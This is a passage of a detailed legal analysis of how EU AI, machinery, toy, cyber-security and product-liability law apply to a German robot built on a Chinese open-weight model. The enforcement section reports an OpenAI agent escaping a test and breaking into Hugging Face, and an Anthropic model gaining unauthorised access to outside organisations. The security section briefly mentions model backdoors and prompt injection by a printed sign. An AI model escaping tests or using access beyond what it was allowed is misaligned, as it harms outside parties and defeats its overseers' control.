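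The developer of a Chinese open-weight model is poorly placed to bear the duties for a robot that uses it, because it cannot limit changes to a file it has already published and may not answer a European regulator. That strengthens the argument for putting duties on the German company, but the AI Act's duties for model providers would be the wrong ones. If the threshold for becoming a provider were a thousandth of the original training compute instead of a third, more robot makers would have to write copyright policies for their own inspection photographs, which would not make workers safer. The company is already responsible for the robot as a product, so it has a reason to check whether fine-tuning made the model worse at detecting people.

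The critics have a stronger case when the modified model moves on to another company, as NVIDIA's further-trained Qwen model does. Suppose three companies in a row each add a fifth of the original computing and publish the result. Together they have added 60%, but none has passed the one-third threshold, and the guidelines do not add up changes by different companies. An integrator at the end of the chain may receive documentation that no longer matches the model. Requiring each company to briefly describe its changes before passing a model on, however much computing they took, would fix this with little extra work.

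The European Commission defends its test mainly as practical, since companies can estimate computing fairly easily and a relative threshold treats small and large models alike. It concedes that computing is an imperfect proxy, that few modifications may now meet the criterion and that the approach may have to change. For ordinary models, only the computing that directly adjusts the weights counts. Generating training scenes in a simulator therefore brings a robot maker no closer to the threshold, however much it spends, even though those scenes may change the robot's behaviour more than anything else the company does.

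The threshold of 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk is also disputed. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models. For example, DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, competed with the best American models of the time but appears to fall below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that the model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

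Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) accept many such limits in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but they defend the compute threshold as a first filter. Regulators can know a model's training compute before release, it is easy to check, and it can show which models deserve a closer look, as long as nobody uses it to decide which precautions are needed. The Act's power to designate models below the threshold fits that view. The threshold is now under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Neither side's argument matters much for the example robot, whose model is far too small to qualify under either approach. The robot is dangerous because it is a 40 kg machine moving near people, a risk that training compute does not measure.

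### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission can now demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how providers must open their models to testing and the procedure for cases that may end in a fine.

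On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, asking about safety, security and training, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers, writes that the AI Office now expects companies to have appointed a representative and prepared their documentation. The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, and the Commission did not name the recipients, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The public therefore cannot tell whether Alibaba or DeepSeek received one.

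The publicly known cases involve American companies. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the Commission documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts testing before a model's release. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including where in the EU the incidents had effects and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

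By late November, no fine against these companies or any other provider had become public. A group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament was still urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Limited staff may partly explain the slow start. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the AI Office had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, little more than one for each company that received a request.

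The best public evidence on Chinese developers comes from the training summaries, which even open-source providers must publish. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin searched for these summaries when enforcement began. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AIAL, 2026) reports only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei had all recently released models. Some Chinese models may still be in their transition period. The researchers may also have missed some summaries, since they had trouble finding even Google's and Anthropic's, but it seems unlikely that they missed summaries from all six companies.

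The summaries that do exist would not help a robot maker much, because they do not show what kinds of workplaces or people the model's training data covered. The team mostly graded them C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. Most providers named Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, without saying which version they had used, and none listed the websites it had crawled itself.

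European authorities have had some success with Chinese developers under other laws, though slowly. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) reports that, after a dispute with Italy's data protection authority, DeepSeek did not appoint an EU representative under the data protection rules until late May 2025, almost five months after the Italian ban. According to the same analysis, South Korea's privacy regulator got the company to cooperate, and its service back online, within ten weeks. Both regulators had leverage because DeepSeek wanted to keep its chatbot users in their countries, and they would have less over a developer that only publishes weights.

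On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the strongest remedy, saying that "in extreme cases" the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a model reached by API, switching off access from the EU would be enough. If the weights are open, the developer and the repositories could delete the uploads, but the Act does not specify what a recall would mean for copies already installed in robots. The authorities can stop the robots more easily through their manufacturer.

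## EU product-safety law for robots, toys and medical devices that contain AI

Under EU product-safety law, the manufacturer of a machine, toy or medical device must assess its risks, show that it meets the safety requirements for that kind of product and put the CE mark on it before sale. The manufacturer does this conformity assessment itself for many products, but for riskier ones it must use a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. The AI Act adds duties for some of the AI in these products, but since July 2026 it has treated robots very differently from toys and medical devices.

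### When a product's AI counts as high-risk

Article 6(1) of the AI Act sets two conditions for the AI in a product to be high-risk. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body. Annex III separately lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and border control.

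The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and changed which AI counts as a safety component. AI now counts if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only adds convenience, automation, efficiency or routine quality control doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An outside assessment that a product needs only because of radio interference doesn't count toward classifying its AI as high-risk, so a Wi-Fi connection alone cannot put the AI in that category.

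The model in the example robot chooses where the robot walks and which gauges it reads, and is not intended to protect anyone. Whether its failure would endanger people depends on the rest of the machine. If a laser scanner and conventional software stop the robot whenever somebody is close, wrongly labelling the floor as clear only delays the robot by a few seconds. Without the scanner, the same error can lead to a broken wrist, and the model looks like a safety component. The model's legal status therefore depends on the German company's engineering, which the Chinese developer does not control.

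The high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The EU postponed the date for products from 2 August 2027 because the technical standards that manufacturers need were late. A company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones without meeting these duties until it significantly changes the design. This favours integrators that hold their own copy of the weights, because they can keep the same model for years. A company that depends on an API may have to switch models when the developer retires the old one, and the switch could count as a significant change.

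### What Article 25 requires

Under the EU AI Act, a manufacturer that sells a toy or medical device under its own name becomes the provider of any high-risk AI safety component inside it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*, 2026). Its main duties then include managing risks, controlling the quality of training data, keeping records and monitoring the product after sale. Other companies can also become providers by putting their name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

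In those three cases the original provider hands over its role, but it must help its successor. The 2026 wording spells out what that help includes:

- technical documentation that is good enough to assess compliance
- the system's known limitations and the ways it fails
- access for testing and validation

This duty looks like what an integrator needs from a foreign developer, but it has two weaknesses. It binds whoever first marketed an AI *system*, so a developer that publishes only weights may owe nothing, because it has released a model. The duty also does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer can do that with one sentence in its terms, and its lawyers will probably recommend it.

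Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool, service or component. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that publish their work under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. The summary on the Service Desk's page mentions the open-source exemption but not this limit, so an integrator that read only the summary could wrongly conclude that a general-purpose model it had downloaded needed no agreement.

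Since the 2026 amendments, large companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower.

### An agreement after an anonymous download

Suppose another German company builds a camera that helps hospitals assess wounds, using the same Chinese open-weight model as the example robot. The company downloaded the model anonymously from a public repository, so the developer doesn't know the company exists. Under the Act, the company is still supposed to have a written agreement with the developer.

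A regulator seems unlikely to accept an Apache 2.0 licence as the agreement. The company could argue that the licence is in writing and that it accepts the terms by using the model. But the licence grants rights and disclaims warranties. It doesn't promise assistance, and it doesn't cover test access, failure modes or help with a conformity assessment. A detailed model card would supply some of the missing information.

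The company could also ask the developer to sign. A large developer such as Alibaba, which sells cloud services, might agree for a paying customer, while a university laboratory might never reply. The company could instead get the same model through a hosting firm that is willing to sign. The host can promise support and a stable version, but it knows no more about the training data than the wound-camera company does.

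Standard terms would be a simpler solution. Article 25 allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model contract terms, and a developer could post them with the weights as an offer that anyone who downloads the model may accept. This would work for developers that want European customers in regulated industries. Other developers would lose very little by ignoring the terms, because the authorities will find it much easier to fine the German company than a foreign developer.

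Article 25 is also in tension with the open-source exemption for model providers. The exemption frees the developer of an open model from supplying information to integrators, while Article 25(4) requires the developer to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what information it will supply. The two rules are compatible if the developer has no duty to supply information by default but must negotiate once its model goes into a high-risk product. In practice, Article 25(4) may have most of its effect earlier, when a medical device manufacturer chooses a base model and rejects those whose developers won't sign an agreement.

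### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets the duties of deployers of high-risk systems, such as the hospital that uses the wound camera. A deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the training and authority to step in
- make sure that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose
- monitor the system, stop using it if it appears dangerous, and tell the provider and the authorities
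- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- inform workers and their representatives before introducing the system at work

Article 26's duties suit what deployers know, such as how poorly a camera performs under the hospital's own lighting. But if the developer never told the provider about a weakness, the provider's instructions won't mention it. Article 26 would have been useful in factories that use robots, but since July 2026 it no longer covers them in most cases.

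### Machinery moves out of the AI Act's main regime

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, including toys and medical devices, alongside those laws. Lawmakers write similar requirements into the product laws in Section B, which cover products such as cars and aircraft, because most of the Act's high-risk duties don't apply to them directly. The European Union moved the Machinery Regulation, which covers most robots, from Section A to Section B.

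Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, only a few of the Act's provisions now apply to a machine whose AI is high-risk, and Articles 25 and 26 are not among them. Article 6(1) still determines whether the AI is high-risk. Article 60a lets member states allow trials in real conditions. Articles 102 to 112 amend other laws and provide for reviews of the Act. The articles on regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under official supervision, apply once the Machinery Regulation contains AI requirements.

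The European Commission must add those requirements through a delegated act, a law it writes under powers from the European Parliament and the Council, the body of national governments. Either can block the act within two months, or four if they extend the period. The act must apply by 2 August 2028. It must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The instruction to the Commission again omits Articles 25 and 26. The Commission could hardly add them on its own initiative, because its power to add health and safety requirements for machines does not cover a duty on a Chinese developer to sign a contract.

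A company that builds a Chinese model into a wound camera has a legal right to an agreement with the developer, but a company that builds the same model into a 40 kg robot can only ask for one.

The AI Act still affects robots in some situations. Model providers' duties apply whatever machine the model is built into. AI that is not high-risk stays under the Act's general rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The robot can also become high-risk through Annex III. If the factory started using the robot's cameras to evaluate workers' performance, Articles 25 and 26 would apply from 2 December 2027, and the factory would probably become the provider because it had given the system a new purpose.

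### The example robot under the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Several of its safety requirements concern machines that move by themselves or learn, though it has no chapter on AI.

| Requirement | Machines it covers | Effect on the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| Work in a fenced zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both | Autonomous mobile machines | Workers share the floor, so the robot must detect them, crouching or not |
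| Give a remote supervisor a full picture and a way to stop the machine; no operation without this function | Autonomous mobile machines, where relevant | The company must design a supervisor's display, and the factory must staff it |
| Prevent changes to settings or rules that could create danger, even while the machine learns | All | The model must not be able to raise its own speed cap |
| Lose the network connection without causing danger | All | The API variant must stop safely when the servers don't reply |
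| Keep a log of safety software versions for five years | All | If a model performs a safety function, new weights should appear in the log |
| Stay within a defined task and space; record safety decisions and keep them for a year | Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy | Depends on what "self-evolving" means |

The German company must carry out a risk assessment that covers foreseeable misuse, prepare technical documentation and sign a declaration of conformity. By signing, it takes responsibility for the whole robot, so it cannot defend itself to a regulator by blaming the model. If the company learns that the robot is unsafe, it must fix, withdraw or recall the robot and inform the authorities.

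The Chinese developer has no duties under the Regulation because a general-purpose model is not intended to perform a safety function. The Regulation does cover software sold separately for that purpose, so a Chinese firm that marketed a person-detection program for robots in the EU would count as a manufacturer. The authorities can ask the German company for source code or programming logic, but the Regulation defines source code as human-readable, which excludes the model's seven billion weights. They could obtain the program that runs the model and still learn little about why it missed the worker.

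### When an outside body must check the robot

Only machines in the categories listed in the Regulation's Annex I may need assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body. Manufacturers assess all other machines themselves. Part A lists six categories that always require a notified body. Two of them concern AI: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For a complete machine, the notified body checks only the learning system. Manufacturers of products in Part B, such as separately sold devices that detect people, do not need a notified body if they follow recognised standards that cover all the requirements.

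The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance firm, points out that this leaves open whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale or also those that stopped learning after training. Most machine-learning products, including the example robot, are in the second group.

There are arguments for both readings. The Regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after it reaches the market, which suggests that a frozen model doesn't count. But one reason for putting a category in Part A is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and a frozen network with seven billion weights is also hard to assess, since nobody can read its rules and check them one by one.

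If the robot relies on a laser scanner and conventional logic to avoid people, the answer hardly matters. The learned model then performs no safety function, so the robot falls outside Annex I and the company can do its own assessment. The scanner, which was the cheapest precaution in the earlier example, also saves the cost of a notified body, and this gives companies a sensible incentive to install it.

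If the company removes the scanner and lets the model detect people, then under the broad reading a notified body must assess that part of the robot, and the AI is high-risk. Under the narrow reading, a frozen detector that the company builds in and never sells separately seems to fit neither Part A nor Part B, so the company could assess it without a notified body. Because the AI Act's definition of high-risk also depends on an outside assessment, the delegated act's requirements would not apply to the detector either. The robot with the weaker design would therefore face lighter regulation. The Commission could prevent this by stating in guidance, or in an amended Annex I, that trained and frozen models are covered.

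### Changes after the sale

Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on all the duties of its manufacturer. The change can be digital, so installing new model weights could qualify. But the definition covers only changes that the original manufacturer did not plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk. The hazard or risk must also require either new guards or protective devices that force a change to the safety control system, or extra measures to ensure stability or strength.

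A factory might fine-tune the robot's model on its own footage and make the robot worse at recognising people. If the scanner still stops the robot in time, the factory has not become the manufacturer. If the factory has to add a second scanner and rewire the stopping system, it probably has. If the only fix is to retrain the model again, the definition doesn't seem to fit, even though the robot is more dangerous than before.

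Importers and distributors face a stricter test and count as manufacturers if they sell the machine under their own name or change it in a way that might affect compliance. A dealer who fine-tunes robots for customers can therefore become a manufacturer more easily than a factory that makes the same change for itself.

These rules don't depend on computing power, unlike the AI Act's one-third threshold for model providers. Even a small change to a machine matters if it makes the machine unsafe. The German company remains responsible for the robot when it sends out new model weights in an update it planned.

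### A toy and a medical device

Toys stay in Section A. The new Toy Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), sets no specific requirements for AI and leaves them to the AI Act. A toy's AI is high-risk if it is a safety component and the toy normally needs an outside assessment, even if the toymaker can avoid that assessment by following recognised standards.

It is unclear whether the AI in Kumma, the talking bear, would qualify as high-risk. Its language model is for chatting, which is not a safety function. But FoloToy's content filter is meant to keep harmful answers away from children, so it is a good candidate for a safety component, and a model that malfunctions by explaining how to light a match arguably endangers health. If the bear's AI were high-risk, FoloToy would become its provider on 2 August 2028 and would need a written agreement with every company whose model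 the bear's owners could choose. These agreements would be much easier to get for models used through an API than for models downloaded anonymously, because OpenAI and Mistral already have accounts and contracts with their customers.

A toy whose AI is not high-risk must still meet the toy law's general safety requirement. A recital says toymakers should consider risks to mental health from connected toys where appropriate. Recitals guide how courts read a law but create no duties. Most of the new rules apply only from 1 August 2030, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

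The classification of medical devices is clearer. A notified body must assess most devices with AI under the EU's medical-device rules, so their AI is automatically high-risk under the AI Act, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains. Only a few low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may avoid this classification. From 2 August 2028, the manufacturer of the wound camera will have to comply with both the device rules and the AI Act.

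How the AI Act applies to these products could still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties can lapse because a product law listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I already gives equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make the medical device rules the main framework for those devices and give the AI Act only a limited role. The Council of the European Union reports that the Parliament aims to vote on its position early in 2027.

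| | Example robot | Talking toy | Wound camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product law | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Toy Safety Regulation, mostly from 1 August 2030 | Medical-device rules, already in force |
| High-risk AI? | Only if a learned safety function needs outside assessment | Unclear | Almost certainly |
| Source of AI requirements | Delegated act, by 2 August 2028 | AI Act, from 2 August 2028 if high-risk | AI Act, from 2 August 2028 |
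| Written agreement with model supplier | Not required | Required if high-risk | Required |
| Article 26 duties for the user | None in ordinary use | None for families, who are not deployers | Yes, for the hospital |

### The dispute over moving machinery

The main argument for the change is that two laws should not regulate the same machine. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that without the change, a manufacturer might have had to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. Industry groups made the same case for medical devices. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps detect cancer in tissue samples, whose maker must already prove that it works and monitor it after sale. Taylor Wessing names BVMed, the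 German medical-device association, among those that lobbied for a single set of rules. Germany and allied governments also pressed for this, according to MedDeviceGuide, though that is a vendor's blog and its account concerns medical devices.

The fear of a double assessment looks exaggerated. For Section A products, the AI Act already required manufacturers to follow the product law's procedure and include the AI requirements in it. They could also combine their risk and quality management documents. They faced one assessment with more requirements, two sets of standards and a shortage of notified bodies qualified in AI. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, had asked for evidence that keeping machinery in Section A was a disproportionate burden.

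Oddly, the exemption went to machinery, which manufacturers mostly assess themselves, while medical devices stayed in Section A. Duplication was most plausible for medical devices, because nearly all those with AI need a notified body. The Parliament had wanted to move medical devices out of Section A too, but the Council's position prevailed, according to MedTech Europe. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, reports that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

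In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, leaders of the European Trade Union Confederation strongly criticise the change and blame it on lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. They describe a forklift that keeps no record of why its AI failed to recognise a worker and apply the emergency brake. They argue that workers will lack AI-specific protection until 2028, that standards cannot replace law, and that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems like that brake.

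Some of this criticism is mistaken. The high-risk duties for products had not begun, and the Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for every product, so the decision to move machinery did not by itself create a gap before then. The final definition clearly covers an emergency brake that exists to prevent collisions. The Machinery Regulation also requires some machines to record safety decisions and keep the records for a year. But the records are available only to the authorities, to check compliance, so the forklift driver and the safety representative still couldn't see them. If a frozen model doesn't count as "self-evolving", there may be no records.

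The worry about what happens after 2028 is better founded. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied automatically at the deadline. Now, if the Commission is late or the Parliament or Council blocks its text, nothing will replace them. industriAll Europe adds that lawmakers had already cut the machine categories needing outside assessment from 25 to six during the 2023 negotiations. EUROGIP is less worried because the law's stated aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but it too says the result depends on the content of the delegated act. The European Commission (2026) has promised to maintain a high level of protection, including for workers, as it writes the implementing rules.

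Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. Where those are missing too, Ahmadi and Haas (2026), two lawyers at Taylor Wessing, advise them to assess risks against current technical standards and keep up with the state of science and technology to limit their liability. A large robot maker can do that, but a small one using a downloaded model will struggle, because the developer has much of the relevant knowledge and without Article 25 nobody has to share it. For foreign models, the loss of Article 25 is more serious than the delay, and the unions' article doesn't mention it.

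### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most products with software, including robots and toys but not medical devices, which have their own rules. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free open-source ones, so that they don't compromise the product's security. A manufacturer that finds a security weakness in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and deal with it in its own product.

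Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting, starting with an early warning within 24 hours. The remaining duties, including due diligence, apply from 11 December 2027, before the AI requirements take effect for any of the three products.

For the example robot, due diligence would mean checking that the weights came from the developer's real account, that nobody altered the file on the way, and that loading it cannot run hidden code. The company could also test whether a printed sign in the camera's view makes the robot ignore its instructions. The developer or an attacker could have trained a backdoor into the model, which is a hidden response that appears only after a particular trigger. The company cannot be sure of finding a backdoor, because it would have to guess the trigger.

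The Act concerns security, so a model that merely fails to recognise a crouching worker does not breach it. The same limit applies to toys. A connected toy that talks or films needs an outside security assessment unless its maker follows recognised standards or holds a suitable security certificate. The assessor could confirm that no stranger can take over the bear, yet miss the faults that PIRG found by talking to it for an hour.

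## EU product liability after 9 December 2026

When a product causes harm despite safety rules, product liability law determines who compensates the victim. The EU's current directive dates from 1985, when few products contained software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces it for any product first supplied or first used after 9 December 2026. The new law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and makes liability strict. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

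### Software, defects and damage

Software counts as a product whether it is installed on a device, downloaded or supplied as an online service. The Directive lists AI systems among its examples and treats their providers as manufacturers, but it doesn't mention model weights. It excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book or bare source code, so a developer could argue that weights are only information. That argument looks weak, because the weights determine what the robot does and the Directive's definition of a component includes intangible items.

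A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including users' lapses of concentration, and any ability of the product to keep learning after sale. A warning in the manual not to crouch near the robot would not make an unsafe robot safe. A court may also find a product defective because another product from the same production series was defective. That could matter for a fleet of 500 robots with the same weights, because they share any fault in those weights.

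The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, so a factory can't use it to recover the cost of a stopped production line. The new rules also remove the old €500 deductible for property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*) and national caps on liability, such as Germany's €85 million cap for injuries from identical products.

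### Who is liable

The Directive can make any of these parties liable:

- The manufacturer of the finished product, including any company that sells it under its own name. It is also liable for defective components that it built in or allowed others to add.
- Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. The Directive treats them as a manufacturer of that product.
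- The component manufacturer, if its defective part made the product defective.
- If either manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the fulfilment company that stores, packs or dispatches the product.
- A distributor, if nobody can identify a liable company in the EU and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. The same applies to some online marketplaces.

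When several companies are liable, the injured person can demand the whole sum from any of them, and the companies divide it among themselves afterwards. No contract can limit what they owe the injured person.

The importer category on this list is hard to apply to a downloaded model. An importer is whoever places a product from outside the EU on the EU market. If the Chinese developer placed the model on the EU market by uploading the weights, the model may have no importer. If the German company did so by selling the robot, the company is the importer of a component in a product for which it is already liable.

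An injured worker might be able to sue a foreign model developer's EU representative over a fault in the model. The Directive covers anyone in the EU who holds a manufacturer's written mandate for specified tasks, and the representative that the developer must appoint under the AI Act seems to fit this description. Developers of free and open-source models usually do not need a representative, so a worker injured because of a fault in one of those models would have one fewer defendant in Europe.

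### Proving that the robot was defective

A worker cannot easily show why a neural network labelled a patch of floor as clear. If the worker presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including summaries that it must compile for the purpose. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents. The order covers only evidence that the defendant has, so the German company would have to produce its test results, its fine-tuning data and the robot's logs, but it could not produce training data that never left China.

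A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, for example because it does not keep logs that EU law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. The Directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

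If the claimant proves a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Another presumption, better suited to AI, applies when technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that the defect or link is likely, without explaining how the AI works or why that makes proof difficult. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

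The injured worker could argue that walking into a person is an obvious malfunction, while the company would reply that overlooking someone in an unusual posture is not comparable to a bottle exploding. The worker could probably do better by showing that a defect is likely. Because the base model is open-weight, the worker's expert could download it and test it on pictures of crouching people. Testing a closed model would require the developer's permission or an account.

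### Defences and software updates

A company can avoid liability by proving, for example, that it did not put the product on the market, that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, or that the defect resulted from obeying the law. It can also use the development risk defence, which requires proof that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. That would be hard to argue in the case of the crouching workers, since the company could have found the fault by testing the robot with a crouching person. The defence is more plausible for a hidden backdoor in the model's weights.

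A component manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that the defect came from the finished product's design or the integrator's instructions. If a model card warned against relying on the model to detect people, the developer could argue that the German company's design was at fault. That seems fair if the warning was clear, but much less fair if the developer knew of the weakness and did not disclose it.

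A manufacturer cannot use the defence that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software, updates or connected services under its control. Control includes being able to supply updates. The German company therefore remains responsible for new weights that it installs in robots already sold. In the API variant, it is also responsible for changes the American developer makes to the model, because it agreed to use that service. A robot that becomes dangerous when its connection drops may also be defective.

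The Directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer can be liable for not supplying one needed to keep the product safe. If an export rule blocked the Chinese developer's corrected model, the German company would still have the old weights and could retrain them, so it might struggle to argue that the fix was outside its control. If the factory refuses an update, the refusal may protect the company from liability for a security weakness that attackers found after the sale, but it is unlikely to help if the model was bad at recognising crouching people from the start.

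An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period.

A substantial modification can also bring an older product under the new rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that an update may have this effect, though ordinary updates don't count as substantial modifications. Under the Machinery Regulation, changes that the manufacturer planned are not substantial, so a routine update to the model weights of a robot sold in 2025 would probably leave it under the old rules.

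### Who pays a €200,000 bill

Suppose the German company sells the example robot in January 2027 without a laser scanner. The robot knocks a crouching worker off a loading platform, and a court sets the damages at €200,000: €50,000 for treatment, €110,000 for lost earnings and €40,000 for pain and suffering. In Germany the worker cannot normally sue their employer over an accident at work. Statutory accident insurance pays for the treatment and part of the lost earnings, and the insurer takes over the worker's claim for those sums. The German company may therefore face claims from an experienced insurer as well as the worker, but it would still owe €200,000 in total.

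If the model was a free download, the worker and the insurer claim from the German company, which has to pay in full even if the fault was already in the Chinese weights. If a court finds that the weights caused 40% of the damage and the missing scanner 60%, the company could try to recover €80,000 from the developer, provided the Directive makes the developer liable.

**If the model was a paid API**, the worker can sue the American developer as well as the German company, and the developer cannot rely on the exemption for free software. The German company is still easier to sue. If it pays the worker and then seeks €80,000 from the developer, their contract can limit what it recovers, because the ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person. API terms commonly cap the developer's liability at the fees paid in the past twelve months. If the German company paid €30,000 in that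 time, it may recover no more than that.

**If the whole robot came from China**, the importer, the Chinese manufacturer and any representative the manufacturer has in the EU are each liable to the worker for the full €200,000. If the importer pays, it can ask the manufacturer to reimburse the full amount, because the importer neither designed nor changed the robot. EU law requires sellers of machines to have a responsible contact in the EU. If a factory orders from a seller that ignores this rule and ships directly from China, the worker may have nobody in Europe to sue under the Directive.

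| | Free Chinese download | Paid American API | Robot imported from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to pay the worker and insurer | German company, €200,000 | German company, €200,000 | Importer, €200,000 |
| Others they could sue | Chinese developer, unless exempt | American developer | Manufacturer and its representative |
| What the payer could claim back | €80,000, unless the developer is exempt | €80,000, perhaps capped at €30,000 | €200,000 |

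To support the 40% share, the German company could run the camera images from the accident through both the original weights and its fine-tuned version. If the original also labels the floor as clear, the fault was there before the fine-tuning. If only the fine-tuned version does, the company probably caused the fault. In the API variant, this test may be impossible if the developer has retired the model.

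### Whether a free model is exempt

The Directive exempts free and open-source software "developed or supplied" outside commercial activity. A model that a university laboratory publishes for research is very likely exempt. It is much less clear whether the exemption covers a model from a commercial developer such as Alibaba.

The wording gives developers some support because it requires only that software be "developed or supplied" outside commercial activity. A lab that charges nothing can argue that its supply meets this test, even if it developed the model as a business. Under the recitals, publishing free and open-source software on an open repository does not normally put it on the market. Their examples of commercial supply include charging a price and collecting personal data for purposes such as marketing, and an anonymous download involves neither. The exemption is also meant to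 protect innovation, which would suffer if developers stopped publishing their models for fear of lawsuits.

On the opposite reading, a company can act commercially without charging. The Directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business, and gives sponsoring campaigns as an example. Giving away a model to win customers for a cloud service is similar. The recitals single out non-profit organisations as suppliers that are in principle not engaged in business, which suggests that courts should look more closely at companies. Reading "developed or supplied" literally would also exempt software that a hobbyist wrote and a company later sold, but under the recitals the Directive applies to software supplied for a price.

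It is also unclear whether open weights count as open-source software. The recitals describe such software as having public source code and being free for anyone to use, change and pass on. Publishing the weights doesn't disclose the data and code that produced them, and some licences restrict who may use them. Meta also asks people who download Llama for contact details, which may count as supply in exchange for personal data.

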